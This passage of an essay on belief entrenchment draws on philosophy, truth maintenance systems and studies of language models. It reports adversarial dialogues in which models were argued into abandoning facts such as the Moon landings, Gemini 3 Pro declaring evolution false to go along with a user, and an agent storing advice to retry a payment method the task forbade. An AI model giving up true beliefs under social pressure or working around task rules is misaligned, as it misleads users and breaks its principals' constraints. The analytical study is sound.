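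All eight models available in October 2025 capitulated, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors from February 2026 held out much longer. A supplement to an earlier version of the study, also by Sokol and colleagues, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted on all five subjects, whereas the current version reports a successful line of attack for every model. Because the study counts one success in five attempts as enough, it shows that capitulation is possible but not how common it is.

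By the standard of evidence, holding firm would have been a virtue here. An appeal to friendship is no more probable if the Earth is flat than if it is round, so it should not change the model's credence at all. The sceptical argument is harder to dismiss because a model can't check its training data independently. But the argument applies equally to every claim, including the user's, so it gives no reason to doubt the Moon landings in particular.

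A model can also reasonably keep a belief when it cannot answer the argument against it. Suppose the argument has five independent steps, each 95% likely to be sound, so the probability that all five hold is 0.77. If the belief starts at 0.9999 and is incompatible with the argument, the formula for dividing blame between a theory and an auxiliary hypothesis lowers the belief only to 0.9996, because almost all the blame goes to the argument. Sokol and colleagues report that none of the models kept a belief on these grounds. Once the models had conceded that they could not validate their own reasoning, they gave up the particular fact as well.

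The same calculation would also favor firmness in a patient who is 99.99% sure that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Firmness in these dialogues is justified only if the belief deserved its high credence beforehand, which the dialogues do not test. They also lack the other half of the matched design, the cases in which the model should revise its belief. A model could do very well in an adversarial dialogue tree even if it would keep insisting that Madrid is the capital of Spain after the Spanish parliament had moved the capital and every newspaper had reported it.

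Changing something irrelevant to a belief can reveal as much about it as presenting strong evidence. Sokol and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality and repeated the challenge to its belief in the Moon landings. This time the model gave way, eventually stating a credence of 50%. Since a friendly manner has no bearing on whether the landings happened, the model's earlier firmness cannot have depended on the evidence alone. Sokol and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had trained the model to hold its position, which is plausible, but the experiment could not establish it.

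### Conspiracy believers and unchanged answers

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gave eight language models real arguments that had or had not persuaded human readers, and found that the models agreed only slightly with the readers about when to change one's mind. Some models changed their minds less often than the readers did, and others more often. But people can be wrong about which arguments should persuade them, so the comparison measures how closely the models' responses resemble people's, not whether those responses are justified.

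Belief in conspiracy theories is a standard example of human resistance to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested how strong that resistance is. They asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they accepted and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, addressing each person's own evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts at correction may have failed partly because they used general rebuttals, which are weak evidence to someone whose reasons they don't address.

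These believers could respond to evidence, but the result does not show that they responded enough. If we read their ratings as credences, a fall of a fifth would take someone from 0.8 to 0.64, for example, which divides the odds by only 2.25. A good rebuttal of a person's main evidence might well justify a larger drop. To distinguish responsiveness from suggestibility, we would also need to know whether an equally fluent conversation based on poor evidence moves people as much.

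All these tests rely on what people and models report, and a report can stay the same while the belief changes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined this problem in *The Belief Update Gate*, using data from 240 people who used an AI assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the trials.

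On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a Bayesian's would have (a slope of 0.494). Among only the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949, close to the Bayesian value of 1, so a general reluctance to learn, with everyone moving half as far as they should, describes the data poorly. The higher slope does not prove that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, because it leaves out the cases where someone wrongly kept their rating.

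People round their ratings, so a rating may stay the same even when the belief behind it has changed. Suppose someone's confidence in the AI is 80% and carries the weight of ten observations. One success should raise it to 82%, and one failure should lower it to 73%. A person who reports only multiples of ten will answer 80% after the success and 70% after the failure, and will seem to ignore the success although their belief moved both times. Biswas and colleagues found that ratings changed less often after successes, but they could not tell rounding from real inertia, fatigue or a special sensitivity to failure. Rounding is unlikely to explain every participant's behavior. Those who never changed a rating in 30 trials had received feedback just as surprising as the others had, and their final ratings were further from the AI's actual accuracy.

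A changed report can also mislead, because the underlying belief may not have changed. In the adversarial dialogues, Gemini 3 Pro declared that evolution is false. When the user demanded that it repeat this without caveats, it withdrew the statement and said it had been going along with the user's framework.

One remedy is to measure a belief in more than one way, because different measures of the same model can give different results. Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to estimate how often a coin lands heads, and separately measured the probability it gave to heads on the next toss. When the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses rose from 25% to 75%, the probability for the next toss rose by 0.37 and the stated estimate by 0.01. An experimenter who had asked only for the estimate would have concluded that the model had learned nothing from the tosses.

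## Tests of how a belief structure grew

Another kind of test looks at how a set of beliefs changed as evidence came in, rather than at what someone believes now or how they respond to a challenge. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wanted to tell science from pseudoscience. He thought a great deal depended on the distinction, and in *Science and Pseudoscience* he recalls that the Catholic Church excommunicated Copernicans and that the Communist Party persecuted Mendelians, the geneticists who followed Gregor Mendel.

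### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos judged whole *research programmes* instead of single theories. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* explains that a programme has a *hard core* of laws that scientists do not revise and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that they may revise. When a prediction fails, they change the belt. Every programme protects its core this way, so doing so is not a fault in itself.

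A programme is progressive if each change to the belt predicts something that the previous version did not, and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the changes only absorb failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls this test a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion, under which a theory is scientific if observations could refute it.

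Astronomers defended Newton's theory by predicting a new planet, Neptune, and this was a progressive change because the prediction came true. They also predicted Vulcan, but that prediction was false. The usual example of degeneration is Ptolemy's astronomy, whose core held that the Earth is at the centre and that heavenly bodies move in circles. When simple circles failed to fit, astronomers added circles around circles, and then more circles around those.

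Lakatos's standard sets no limit on how long a programme may go without a success, so an astronomer who was still looking for Vulcan after ten years could reasonably have asked for another five.

### Jane's conspiracy

The mathematician Ben Goertzel (1994), in *Chaotic Logic*, builds on Lakatos but applies the idea to individual minds. Goertzel defines a belief system as a set of beliefs that, on balance, strengthen one another. Its *coherence* is the sum of how much greater confidence in each belief raises or lowers the believer's confidence in each of the others. This sum must be positive, though some pairs of beliefs may conflict. The support is psychological and need not be logical, so the same beliefs may form a system in one mind but not in another.

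Goertzel's main claim is that belief systems are *attractors*. An attractor is a state, or a narrow range of states, that a changing system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance, like a marble in a bowl. In Goertzel's account of how the mind changes, all connected mental processes act on one another, the patterns they recognise in one another become the next set of processes, and the cycle repeats. A belief system is an attractor if its members keep producing one another through this cycle.

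The example is "Jane", a woman with paranoid delusions whom Goertzel knew. Jane believed that conspirators were poisoning her food and following her over thousands of miles. When someone suggested another explanation, she concluded that they were either stupid or part of the plot. Goertzel reduces the system to seven beliefs:

- **The general belief:** a group is conspiring against me.
- **Particular conspiracies:** the group poisons my food, includes my friends and co-workers, and causes my leg pain.
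- **Experiences:** my food tastes bad, my friends and co-workers are unpleasant to me, and my leg hurts.

Each of these beliefs helps to produce others. Believing in three particular conspiracies suggests a general one. Once Jane believes in the general one and has two examples of it, bad-tasting food suggests poison to her. Someone who thinks her co-workers are plotting will also notice more unpleasantness in what they do. Her belief in the conspiracy may persist even as its details change from day to day.

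Jane's belief structure began with a fairly ordinary suspicion. When a professor asked her about a self-help group she belonged to, she concluded that people were discussing her behind her back. Goertzel does not call this step unjustified, because minds work largely by trial and error and a wrong guess is not a fault. After a few bad meals and unpleasant encounters, her general belief was so strong that she could use it to explain anything, and she no longer needed a plausible story about who was responsible.

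This is a reconstruction of one acquaintance's history, and Goertzel did not test it. A simulation could show whether beliefs linked like Jane's settle into such a state, but it would need a probability for each step from one belief to another, and nobody had measured those probabilities.

### Conservatism and irrelevance

Goertzel finds two marks of dogmatism in how Jane explains events. *Conservatism* means that her explanations hardly vary. Its measure is the difference in structure between her explanations of two events, divided by the difference between the events. A system is conservative if this ratio is generally small. *Irrelevance* means that her explanations have nothing to do with the details of the events. Its measure is the amount of pattern that emerges from an explanation and its event together, which is very small when the explanation is irrelevant.

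Suppose a stomach ache and a failed exam differ by 8 on some scale. Jane's explanations ("they poisoned me", "they spoke to the examiner") might differ by 1, a ratio of about 0.13. A doctor and a tutor who looked into the two events might give explanations that differ by 6, a ratio of 0.75. Goertzel does not supply the scale, so anyone applying the formula has to rely on judgement.

Judging by conservatism alone also seems to rule out good science, since Newton explained the tides, falling apples and the orbits of planets by the same law. Irrelevance is the safer mark here, because Newton's law implies roughly when high tide will come, while "they did it" implies nothing about which meal will taste bad. One could also answer that Newton's explanations differ in structure, because each includes its own masses and distances.

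Goertzel calls a system with neither mark *dialogical* and a closed one *monological*. The difference resembles the one between ordinary and self-sealing theories, but it depends on a whole series of explanations and can't be seen in a single statement of the belief.

### Galileo, before anyone could check

Galileo believed that what the telescope showed in the sky was really there, but nobody at the time could check this independently. Critics pointed out that observers agreed about what they saw when they aimed a telescope at something on Earth, but often disagreed when they aimed it at the sky. Galileo could only reply that the observer's eye or that particular lens must be faulty. Jane would have answered the same way. Galileo's maps of the Moon were badly wrong.

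Goertzel accepts that Galileo reasoned partly as a dogmatist, but distinguishes him from Jane by what their beliefs led to. Anyone who accepted Galileo's belief could map the stars, compare instruments and work out why observers disagreed. Jane's belief gave her no reason to investigate anything, because she thought she already knew the answer. Goertzel calls Galileo's belief system *productive*, meaning that new patterns emerged in the minds of those who held it.

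However, a belief structure can be productive without being justified. Astrologers have produced very complex charts and theories. Goertzel admits that if the telescope had been misleading, Galileo's followers would have built an elaborate theory about the workings of a gadget.

Goertzel makes a more serious concession, that a sound system in its early stages "may be indistinguishable from a monological one". His rule allows a belief system to be unresponsive to tests only while it is developing. People can tell only in retrospect whether a system was merely young. Until then they have to guess from similar cases, and their guesses depend on their own belief systems, so Goertzel gives up hope of a fully objective theory of justification.

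A belief structure can take a long time to develop. Copernicus's followers could not convincingly explain why objects don't fly off a moving Earth until around Newton's time, well over a century later. A judge who gave them fifty years to explain it would have ruled against them.

### How much support comes from inside

Goertzel argues that irrational belief systems get too much of their support from themselves and too little from the rest of the mind. He proposes testing rationality by asking how much of a system's support is internal and how much is external, which he calls "perhaps the most objective test."

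He gives no formula for the share, but a constructed example shows how one might work. In a graph with a dot for each belief, each observation that favours a belief counts as one unit of support, and so does each link by which one belief supports another. The internal share is the number of links divided by the total number of links and observations.

The structure starts with two beliefs, "someone is plotting against me" and "my co-workers are involved", which support each other. Two unpleasant remarks support them from outside. Growth like Jane's adds beliefs about poisoned food and leg pain, with one observation for each. All four beliefs then support one another, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 links. A system that grows like Galileo's has the same structure, but its owner has actively gathered 36 observations.

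| | Beliefs | Links | Observations | Internal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| After growth like Jane's | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| After growth like Galileo's | 4 | 12 | 36 | 12/48 = 0.25 |

The first row is Goertzel's concession in numbers, since at that stage nothing separates the two.

The share of support that is internal also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If the boundary includes everything a person believes, all support except observation is internal, but if it includes only one belief, none is. The share also depends on the system's size. Ten beliefs that all support one another have 90 links, so a tightly connected system will look worse as it grows unless support from observation grows as fast.

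Deciding what to count as an observation is harder still. Jane thought that people wearing the same colour as her were following her. If she counted 32 such sightings as observations, her internal share would fall to 0.25, the same as Galileo's. But strangers wear matching colours about as often whether or not anyone is following her, so each sighting has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should count for almost nothing. Her co-workers may really have been unpleasant, but her own hostility may have caused it.

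### Evidence that the belief helped to make

Hughes's *Epistemic Feedback Loops* examines cases in which a person responds well to evidence they should not have had. Camille, an intimidating chief executive, wishes that her company were financially stable. Without realising it, she pressures the finance director to tell her that it is, and then believes what the director says. Levi fears that his football teammates dislike him, so he unconsciously seeks out signs that they like him and avoids signs that they don't. Because of an unconscious racial bias, Finn suspects that his neighbour is angry, and the suspicion makes the neighbour's neutral face look angry to him.

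These people respond correctly to their evidence, but the way they acquired it is faulty. Suppose a finance director who felt free to speak would report stability 95% of the time if the company were stable and 10% of the time if it were not. The report would have a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and would raise Camille's credence that the company is stable from 0.50 to 0.90. If pressure on the director raises the two reporting rates to 99% and 90%, the ratio is 1.1 and her credence should rise only to 0.52. Camille doesn't know about the pressure, so her credence still rises to 0.90.

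Camille would pass a test of response, but another patient whom Hughes mentions would fail it because he misread the evidence. He took pictures of fruit on his wife's social media page as a sign that she was having an affair.

Some loops are harmless. Josie wants to be comfortable, so she lies down on the sofa and comes to believe that she is. Her wish produced the evidence for her belief, just as Camille's did, but she would not feel comfortable if she weren't. Hughes explains the difference by asking whether a way of acquiring evidence could mislead even in normal circumstances, as pressure on a subordinate easily could and lying on a sofa could not. An observer who has found a loop therefore also needs to find out how often that kind of loop misleads people.

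Hughes cites the argument that Stalin's paranoia was a main cause of the Soviet Terror of 1936–38. Officials under pressure to find saboteurs forced people to confess, and the party's leaders then took the confessions as proof. If torture makes the innocent confess as readily as the guilty, the confessions are not evidence of guilt, however many there are.

### Whether the order of evidence can matter

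Levi's early fear shaped what he found out later, which suggests comparing people who met the same evidence in different orders. For a Bayesian the order makes no difference, because multiplying odds by 4 and then by 1/4 gives the same result as multiplying by 1/4 and then by 4. Kelly (2008) calls the general requirement that order not matter the *Commutativity of Evidence Principle* in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*.

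Someone who dismisses all evidence against what they already believe violates the requirement that beliefs not depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree. A dogmatist with no initial opinion will believe the first one they consult and dismiss the second, so their view may depend on an irrelevant fact, such as whose office was closer.

But Kelly thinks that people who become more extreme after reading mixed evidence usually give unwelcome studies *more* attention, and so find more flaws in them and more alternative explanations for their results. The flaws are often real. Suppose five studies support a claim and five oppose it. Taken at face value, each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction, but three on each side have a hidden flaw that makes them worthless. A supporter who finds only the flaws in the opposing studies is left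 with five studies for the claim and two against, which favours it by 8 to 1. An opponent who finds only the flaws in the supporting studies ends up with 8 to 1 against it. Equal scrutiny would have left two studies on each side.

Kelly argues that such readers do not violate the principle. They have the same evidence in the narrow sense, which is the data, but not in the broad sense, which includes the alternative explanations they know of. Darwin's theory, for example, weakened the case for a designer as soon as people knew of it, even before they had reason to prefer it. The order in which someone meets the data can affect which explanations they discover, but given those explanations, the order no longer matters.

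Kelly holds that this kind of luck does not make a belief unreasonable. If your only informant about Leopold passes on everything bad and withholds everything good, you may reasonably think badly of him. Once you learn that the informant is doing this, you must adjust your opinion. Likewise, people who learn that they examine unwelcome evidence more closely should lower their confidence in the beliefs that have benefited from this habit.

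Kelly and Hughes therefore seem to disagree about someone like Levi. By Kelly's standard, his belief could be reasonable until he learns how he came by his evidence, whereas Hughes considers it irrational, or at least defective, from the start. Kelly concedes that intuitions are less firm when the bias lies in the believer and not in an informant. If justified resistance depends on how reliable the sources are as well as on their content, Hughes has the better case. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because an observer can tell Levi how he selected his evidence. If his confidence does not then fall, both philosophers would fault him.

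### Beliefs that outlast what caused them

A system shows *hysteresis* when its present state depends on how it got there as well as on present conditions. Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022), in *Belief traps*, use hysteresis to explain why people get stuck in harmful beliefs. In their model, the evidence a person perceives strengthens a belief, and the belief influences how the person perceives evidence.

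In an extreme version, with invented numbers, a person believes a claim whenever the evidence they perceive is above 0. If they believe the claim, they perceive the evidence as 3 higher than it objectively is, and if they disbelieve it, as 3 lower. When the objective evidence is −2, a believer perceives +1 and keeps believing, while a disbeliever perceives −5. The believer stops believing only when the objective evidence falls to −3, and then won't believe again until it rises above +3.

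The trap requires both a strong bias and black-and-white thinking. People whose confidence changes more gradually respond smoothly to the evidence. Scheffer and colleagues assume the bias to show what follows from it, so their model explains how a trap could work but doesn't establish how many beliefs are in one.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, looked for hysteresis in groups of language models. They used forecasts such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston" as claims, and changed the temperature to make them less plausible. They told a model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim and measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. For Mistral-7B, one of the two models they tested, this probability reached 50% when about 2 peers had accepted a plausible claim, 5 a borderline one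 and 10 an implausible one.

They then linked 30 such agents in a network and made some of them "zealots", who believed the claim permanently. They raised the share of zealots step by step, then lowered it back to zero, and recorded how many agents believed the claim at each step. If belief depended only on the current share of zealots, the curves for the rising and falling shares would coincide. The area between them measures the hysteresis.

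| Claim | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| Borderline | 0.159 | 0.096 |
| Implausible | 0.248 | 0.252 |

Less plausible claims took more pressure to establish, but once every agent believed a claim, they all kept believing it after the pressure was gone. The zero for the plausible claim reflects how readily Mistral's agents accepted it. They reached full agreement at once and stayed there as the zealots were removed, so the zero does not mean that belief faded. An observer who saw only the end would have found unanimous agreement on all three claims and could not have told which had needed zealots.

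Keeping a belief after its cause has gone can be justified. Pupils, for example, should still believe in arithmetic after the teacher leaves the room. The problem here is that the agents' only evidence about the weather was one another's agreement. Once the zealots had gone, the internal share of support for their belief was 1.

The experiment probably exaggerates how easily this happens. The standard instructions told each agent that it tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept unless the claim is clearly false, so the agents were partly following instructions when they agreed with the group. Both models are small, and the agents never saw evidence against the forecast, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group of stronger models would keep a false consensus after seeing such evidence.

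### Agents that read their own notes

A single agent can also reinforce its own beliefs. Many language-model agents store conclusions in an external memory for use in later tasks. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never discovers that the fault was temporary. The paper calls this *self-reinforcing error*. It has the same structure as a dogmatic prior, which keeps an agent from taking the action that would correct that prior.

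Their remedy is to store several possible conclusions, each with a probability. When a new observation supports a conclusion, its probability *p* rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99, where Δ is the strength of the observation. With Δ = 0.5, two supporting observations raise a conclusion's probability from 0.7 to 0.85 and then to 0.925. The researchers tested this method by planting false conclusions in the memories of agents doing simulated household tasks. It corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions, taking 4.75 steps on average.

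Making a conclusion easier to correct doesn't ensure that its resistance to revision is justified. The formula treats each timeout as independent, though ten of them may come from one outage. And when an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25 whether it had one good observation behind it or fifty.

An agent can also write an error into its memory as advice. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a task forbids paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. The agent tries to pay with one, the payment fails, and the agent blames the order of its steps. It then stores advice to reorder them and try again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes *propagation*, in which such an error affects what an agent does, from *reproduction*, in which the results lead the agent to write the error down again in a new rule. Only reproduction makes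 the error appear to have a second source.

An experiment by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, shows most clearly how much the early steps matter. They gave an agent a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of them with the same false figure. At each step, the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. After 150 steps, the store was mostly false in 173 of 220 runs, mostly true in 39, and in between in 8. In an initial set of 15 runs, the state of the store after two steps already predicted the outcome of 12, and its state after thirty steps predicted no better.

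Chen and colleagues also gave agents a fixed number of guaranteed true records at different times. Without these records, 47% of the runs ended mostly false. This fell to 40% when the records were added at the end, 33% when they were spread out, and 20% when they were added at the beginning. The effect of the same evidence therefore depended on when it arrived, which violates the commutativity principle. A Bayesian who knew which records were copies of its own answers would have ignored the copies and reached the same beliefs regardless of when the true records arrived.

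When the researchers added a consistency check, which let the agent store an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records, the false share rose to 99.3% for every model, because the majority was false to begin with. Knowledge from outside the store did help. In a version with real facts, the models repeated a falsehood that appeared in every record with probability 0.71 for the facts they knew least well and 0.41 for those they knew best.

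Signs that an agent is stuck do not reliably show that it is wrong. *Beyond Memory* (2026) counted how often long-running agents went in circles, drifted or stagnated. On one benchmark, this happened in 74% of cases for Kimi-K3 and 53% for GLM-5.3, yet Kimi-K3's final answers were more accurate.

### Drift as context accumulates

Beliefs can also change without any stored conclusion, because a conversation has grown longer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted, compared with 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted.

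Models' beliefs also changed through reading alone, without anyone arguing with them. After models read up to 80,000 words by political thinkers and historical figures, 27.2% of Grok 4's answers to political questions had shifted. When GPT-5 chose its own reading, only 1.7% of its answers shifted.

The researchers also measured behaviour, by giving models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. In debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted in 40.0% of cases, far more often than its stated beliefs did.

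This drift is the opposite of belief entrenchment in He and colleagues' sense, in which a model becomes surer of what it already thought. Neither the size nor the direction of a shift shows whether it was justified. Someone who reads a long book by a good conservative thinker may have reason to become more conservative, but they should allow for not having read the reply, as with the informant who reported only Leopold's faults. A better test would be to give a model the same books in different orders. Any difference in its final answers could not come from the books' content, so it would set a lower limit on how much of the drift is unjustified.

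### Sound science supports itself too

The obvious objection to all these tests is that good theories also grow by mutual support. Goertzel himself notes that at the height of Newtonian physics, scientists trusted its explanation of one phenomenon partly because it explained others so well. Everyone also needs such support in everyday life. We believe that the outside world is real because we can feel it with our bodies, and that our bodies are real partly because of how they interact with the outside world.

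Kelly adds that scientists routinely treat evidence unequally. They work hard to reconcile anomalies with the accepted theory, and spend little time looking for other explanations of what it already explains. Calling this unreasonable would be strange, since nobody has time to keep reopening every question.

Goertzel argues that a belief system must balance internal support, which helps it survive temporary failures, with contact with evidence, which lets it learn. As Newtonian explanations declined in quality, each depended increasingly on the others for support. Newton's theory never explained the orbit of Mercury, for instance. On this view, the trend in the internal share of support is more informative than its level, and a rising share is a warning even in a theory with centuries of success.

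Some mutual support is legitimate, so proportion is not the whole answer. Suppose each of five explanations has its own evidence worth one unit of log-odds (a doubling of the odds), and a fifth of that is also good evidence for each of the other four. The total support for each explanation should then be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 units. Starting from even odds, that gives odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a credence of 0.78.

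If the believer also passes on the support that each explanation receives from the others, some of that support returns to where it started. The total *x* for each explanation satisfies *x* = 1 + 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 5, odds of 32 to 1 and a credence of 0.97. The additional 3.2 units come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, as in circular inference. With a sixth explanation, the equation becomes *x* = 1 + *x*, which has no solution, and the believer's confidence grows without limit even though each explanation has only one unit of evidence of its own.

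Both believers have the same five explanations, the same evidence and links between them. The first has let the explanations support one another and is justified, while the second is far too confident. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know which support had already been counted, and a program can track that only if it stores the reasons for each belief.

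## Recording where a belief came from

Programs that store the reasons for their beliefs have existed since the 1970s. The best-known design is the truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle of MIT published in 1979. It records the sources and inferences that each belief rests on, so an observer can check whether the same support has been counted twice.

### How a truth maintenance system works

Doyle's program represents each belief as a *node* and attaches one or more *justifications* to it. A typical justification has two lists and is valid when the program believes everything on the first and nothing on the second. For the commuter's belief that the last train leaves at 23:40, the first list would contain "the timetable gives 23:40" and the second "a strike has cancelled the train". The justification for a premise, such as a direct observation, has two empty lists, so it is always valid.

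A node with a valid justification is *in*, and any other node is *out*. The negation of a claim has its own node, so a claim that is out is not necessarily disbelieved. Doyle (2010), in *Toward a quantitative theory of belief change*, sets out the four combinations. The system believes a claim if the claim is in and its negation is out, and disbelieves the claim if the reverse is true. If both are in, its beliefs conflict, and if both are out, it has no opinion. When the commuter learns of the strike, the justification for 23:40 fails and the belief goes out, along with anything that depended on it, such as a plan to stay for dessert.

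In the simplest case, where the second lists are all empty, retraction takes four steps:

1. The program withdraws a premise.
2. It marks as undecided every node whose support ran through that premise, however many steps away.
3. It looks for an undecided node with a justification that uses only nodes already in, labels that node in, and repeats the search.
4. When it finds no more, it labels the remaining undecided nodes out.

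The third step prevents circular support. Suppose the program holds two of Jane's beliefs, that a group is plotting against her and that the group poisons her food. It first accepted the plot because a professor asked her an odd question. It then accepted the poisoning because of the plot and a bad meal, and the poisoning became a second justification for the plot. When the program learns that the professor asked everyone that question, it withdraws the first justification, and both beliefs become undecided. Each could come back in only if the other were already in, so both go out, although the bad meal remains on record. A program that only checked whether each belief still had a valid-looking justification would keep both, because each would still justify the other.

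The stored links also help when two beliefs contradict each other. Where an AGM agent would consult its entrenchment ordering, Doyle's program traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. In the 2010 report, Doyle complains that theories of entrenchment do not explain "why or how one belief becomes more entrenched than another". Stored reasons supply part of the explanation, because a belief with ten separate justifications can survive the loss of nine. But these reasons do not always determine which assumption to withdraw, so the program still needs a rule for choosing.

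### Ten readings with one root

Such a program can easily handle learner B, who read one report ten times, if it records each reading properly. The report is a premise that justifies ten nodes, one for each reading, and each of these nodes justifies the claim. The claim therefore has ten justifications, as learner A's does, but all of B's lead back to one premise.

A later design, Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986, labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions sufficient to support it. Ten arguments from the same report yield the same set, so the program stores it only once.

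| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications for the claim | 10 | 10 |
| Sets of assumptions in its label | 10 | 1 |
| Effect of withdrawing one report | the claim stays in | the claim goes out |
| Odds if each set counts once | 1024 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Odds after the contrary report | 256 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

Neither program calculates odds, so the last two rows add Bayes' theorem to the stored record. They match what each learner's evidence warrants.

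The result depends on what B recorded. If B mistakes each reading for a new report, it will record ten premises, and the program will give it the same label as A. The program can preserve the distinction between a source and a copy only after something else has made it.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, apply the same idea to AI agents that keep long-term memories. When several summaries or search results from one original look like a consensus, they call the error *false corroboration*. Under their rule, two records are independent only if each has at least one recognised source and they have no original source in common. He and Yu describe the rule as conservative, and it is strict about copies, but it does not rule out faults that separate sources share. For example, two thermometers from the same badly calibrated batch give readings with different origins, but both are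 wrong in the same direction.

### People lose track of their reasons

People rarely keep records of this kind. Most people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but could not say how they learned it. Truth maintenance systems follow what Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) calls a *foundations theory*, on which a belief is justified only while it has reasons that trace back to something secure. Harman objects that people who followed this theory would have to give up every belief whose reasons they had forgotten, and would have very few left. He prefers a *coherence theory*, on which people may keep a belief that fits with the rest of what they believe until they have a particular reason to doubt it.

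Harman drew on experiments that Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published in 1975. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told them that they had done well or badly, then revealed that the scores had been chosen at random beforehand. After this debriefing, participants given high scores still rated their own ability higher than participants given low scores rated theirs. In a second experiment, people who had watched both the test and the debriefing made the same mistake about the participants. A fuller debriefing, which also explained that impressions tend to persist after the evidence for them is discredited, generally corrected the participants' views of themselves.

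On Harman's account, the participants did not realise that their opinion of themselves rested only on the scores. Harman accepts the principle that people should drop a belief if they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. But someone who keeps no record of their reasons cannot easily tell when the principle applies.

A high score may have led an individual participant to notice real signs of insight in themselves, which the debriefing did not discredit. This cannot justify the difference between the groups, because the experimenters had assigned the scores at random, so the groups should have been equally able on average. Once participants knew the scores were random, they also had reason to doubt any signs the false score had led them to notice.

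Defenders of foundations theories can accept the experiments, since a theory of what people should believe need not describe what they actually believe. On such a theory, it is a mistake to keep a belief after its only evidence is gone. The problem of storage needs a different answer, and one is that a person can keep a summary instead of the full record. Remembering that Canberra is the capital of Australia is itself some reason to believe it, because such memories are often right.

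The summary is inadequate when a source turns out to be unreliable. Suppose someone remembers 1,000 yes-or-no facts, 50 from each of 20 books, and expects 95% of them to be right. One book turns out to be a fabrication, so its claims are right only half the time. If the person recorded which book each fact came from, they can lower their credence in those 50 facts to 0.5 and leave the other 950 alone. Otherwise, they must lower their credence in all 1,000 to about 0.93, which is still well calibrated on average but far too high for the 50 claims and slightly too low for the rest.

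### When a belief's origin should weaken it

The origin of a belief matters to its justification only if the belief still depends on that origin for support. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is known as the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure during a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence about benzene, but chemists accept the structure because of later experiments.

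The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a harder case. He studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but he noticed that people who had studied at Harvard in the same period mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the arguments, yet their beliefs seemed to depend on where they had happened to study.

Roger White's "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) argues that learning of such an influence is not automatically a reason for doubt. Every belief has causes, and many of them have nothing to do with whether it is true. The discovery matters when it also gives the believer evidence of a mistake. Katia Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) turns this into the principle that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that does not presuppose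 the belief in question. Vavova does not require an independent reason to think oneself reliable. Nobody could give one for all of their perception and reasoning at once, so requiring it would lead to general scepticism.

Under this principle, Cohen should not answer the challenge by saying that the Oxford arguments are sound, since the two groups dispute that. The split between the universities is some independent evidence that a philosophical education is an unreliable guide to this question, though it does not show which side is wrong.

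In simple cases, likelihood ratios give the size of the correction. Suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim, hears it from an apparent expert, and treats the testimony as having a likelihood ratio of 9. Their credence rises to 0.9. If they then learn that the expert chose the answer by tossing a coin, the ratio should have been 1, and they should return to 0.5. If they also have separate evidence with a ratio of 3, they should return only to 0.75. Going lower would be the genetic fallacy, because the coin toss is not evidence for or against the claim.

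The same reasoning applies to the Capgras patient who learns that brain damage has removed the normal feeling of familiarity. The feeling would now be missing whether or not the spouse were an impostor, so its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The probability that the spouse is an impostor therefore stays close to its prior, which is tiny.

### Agents that store what a conclusion depends on

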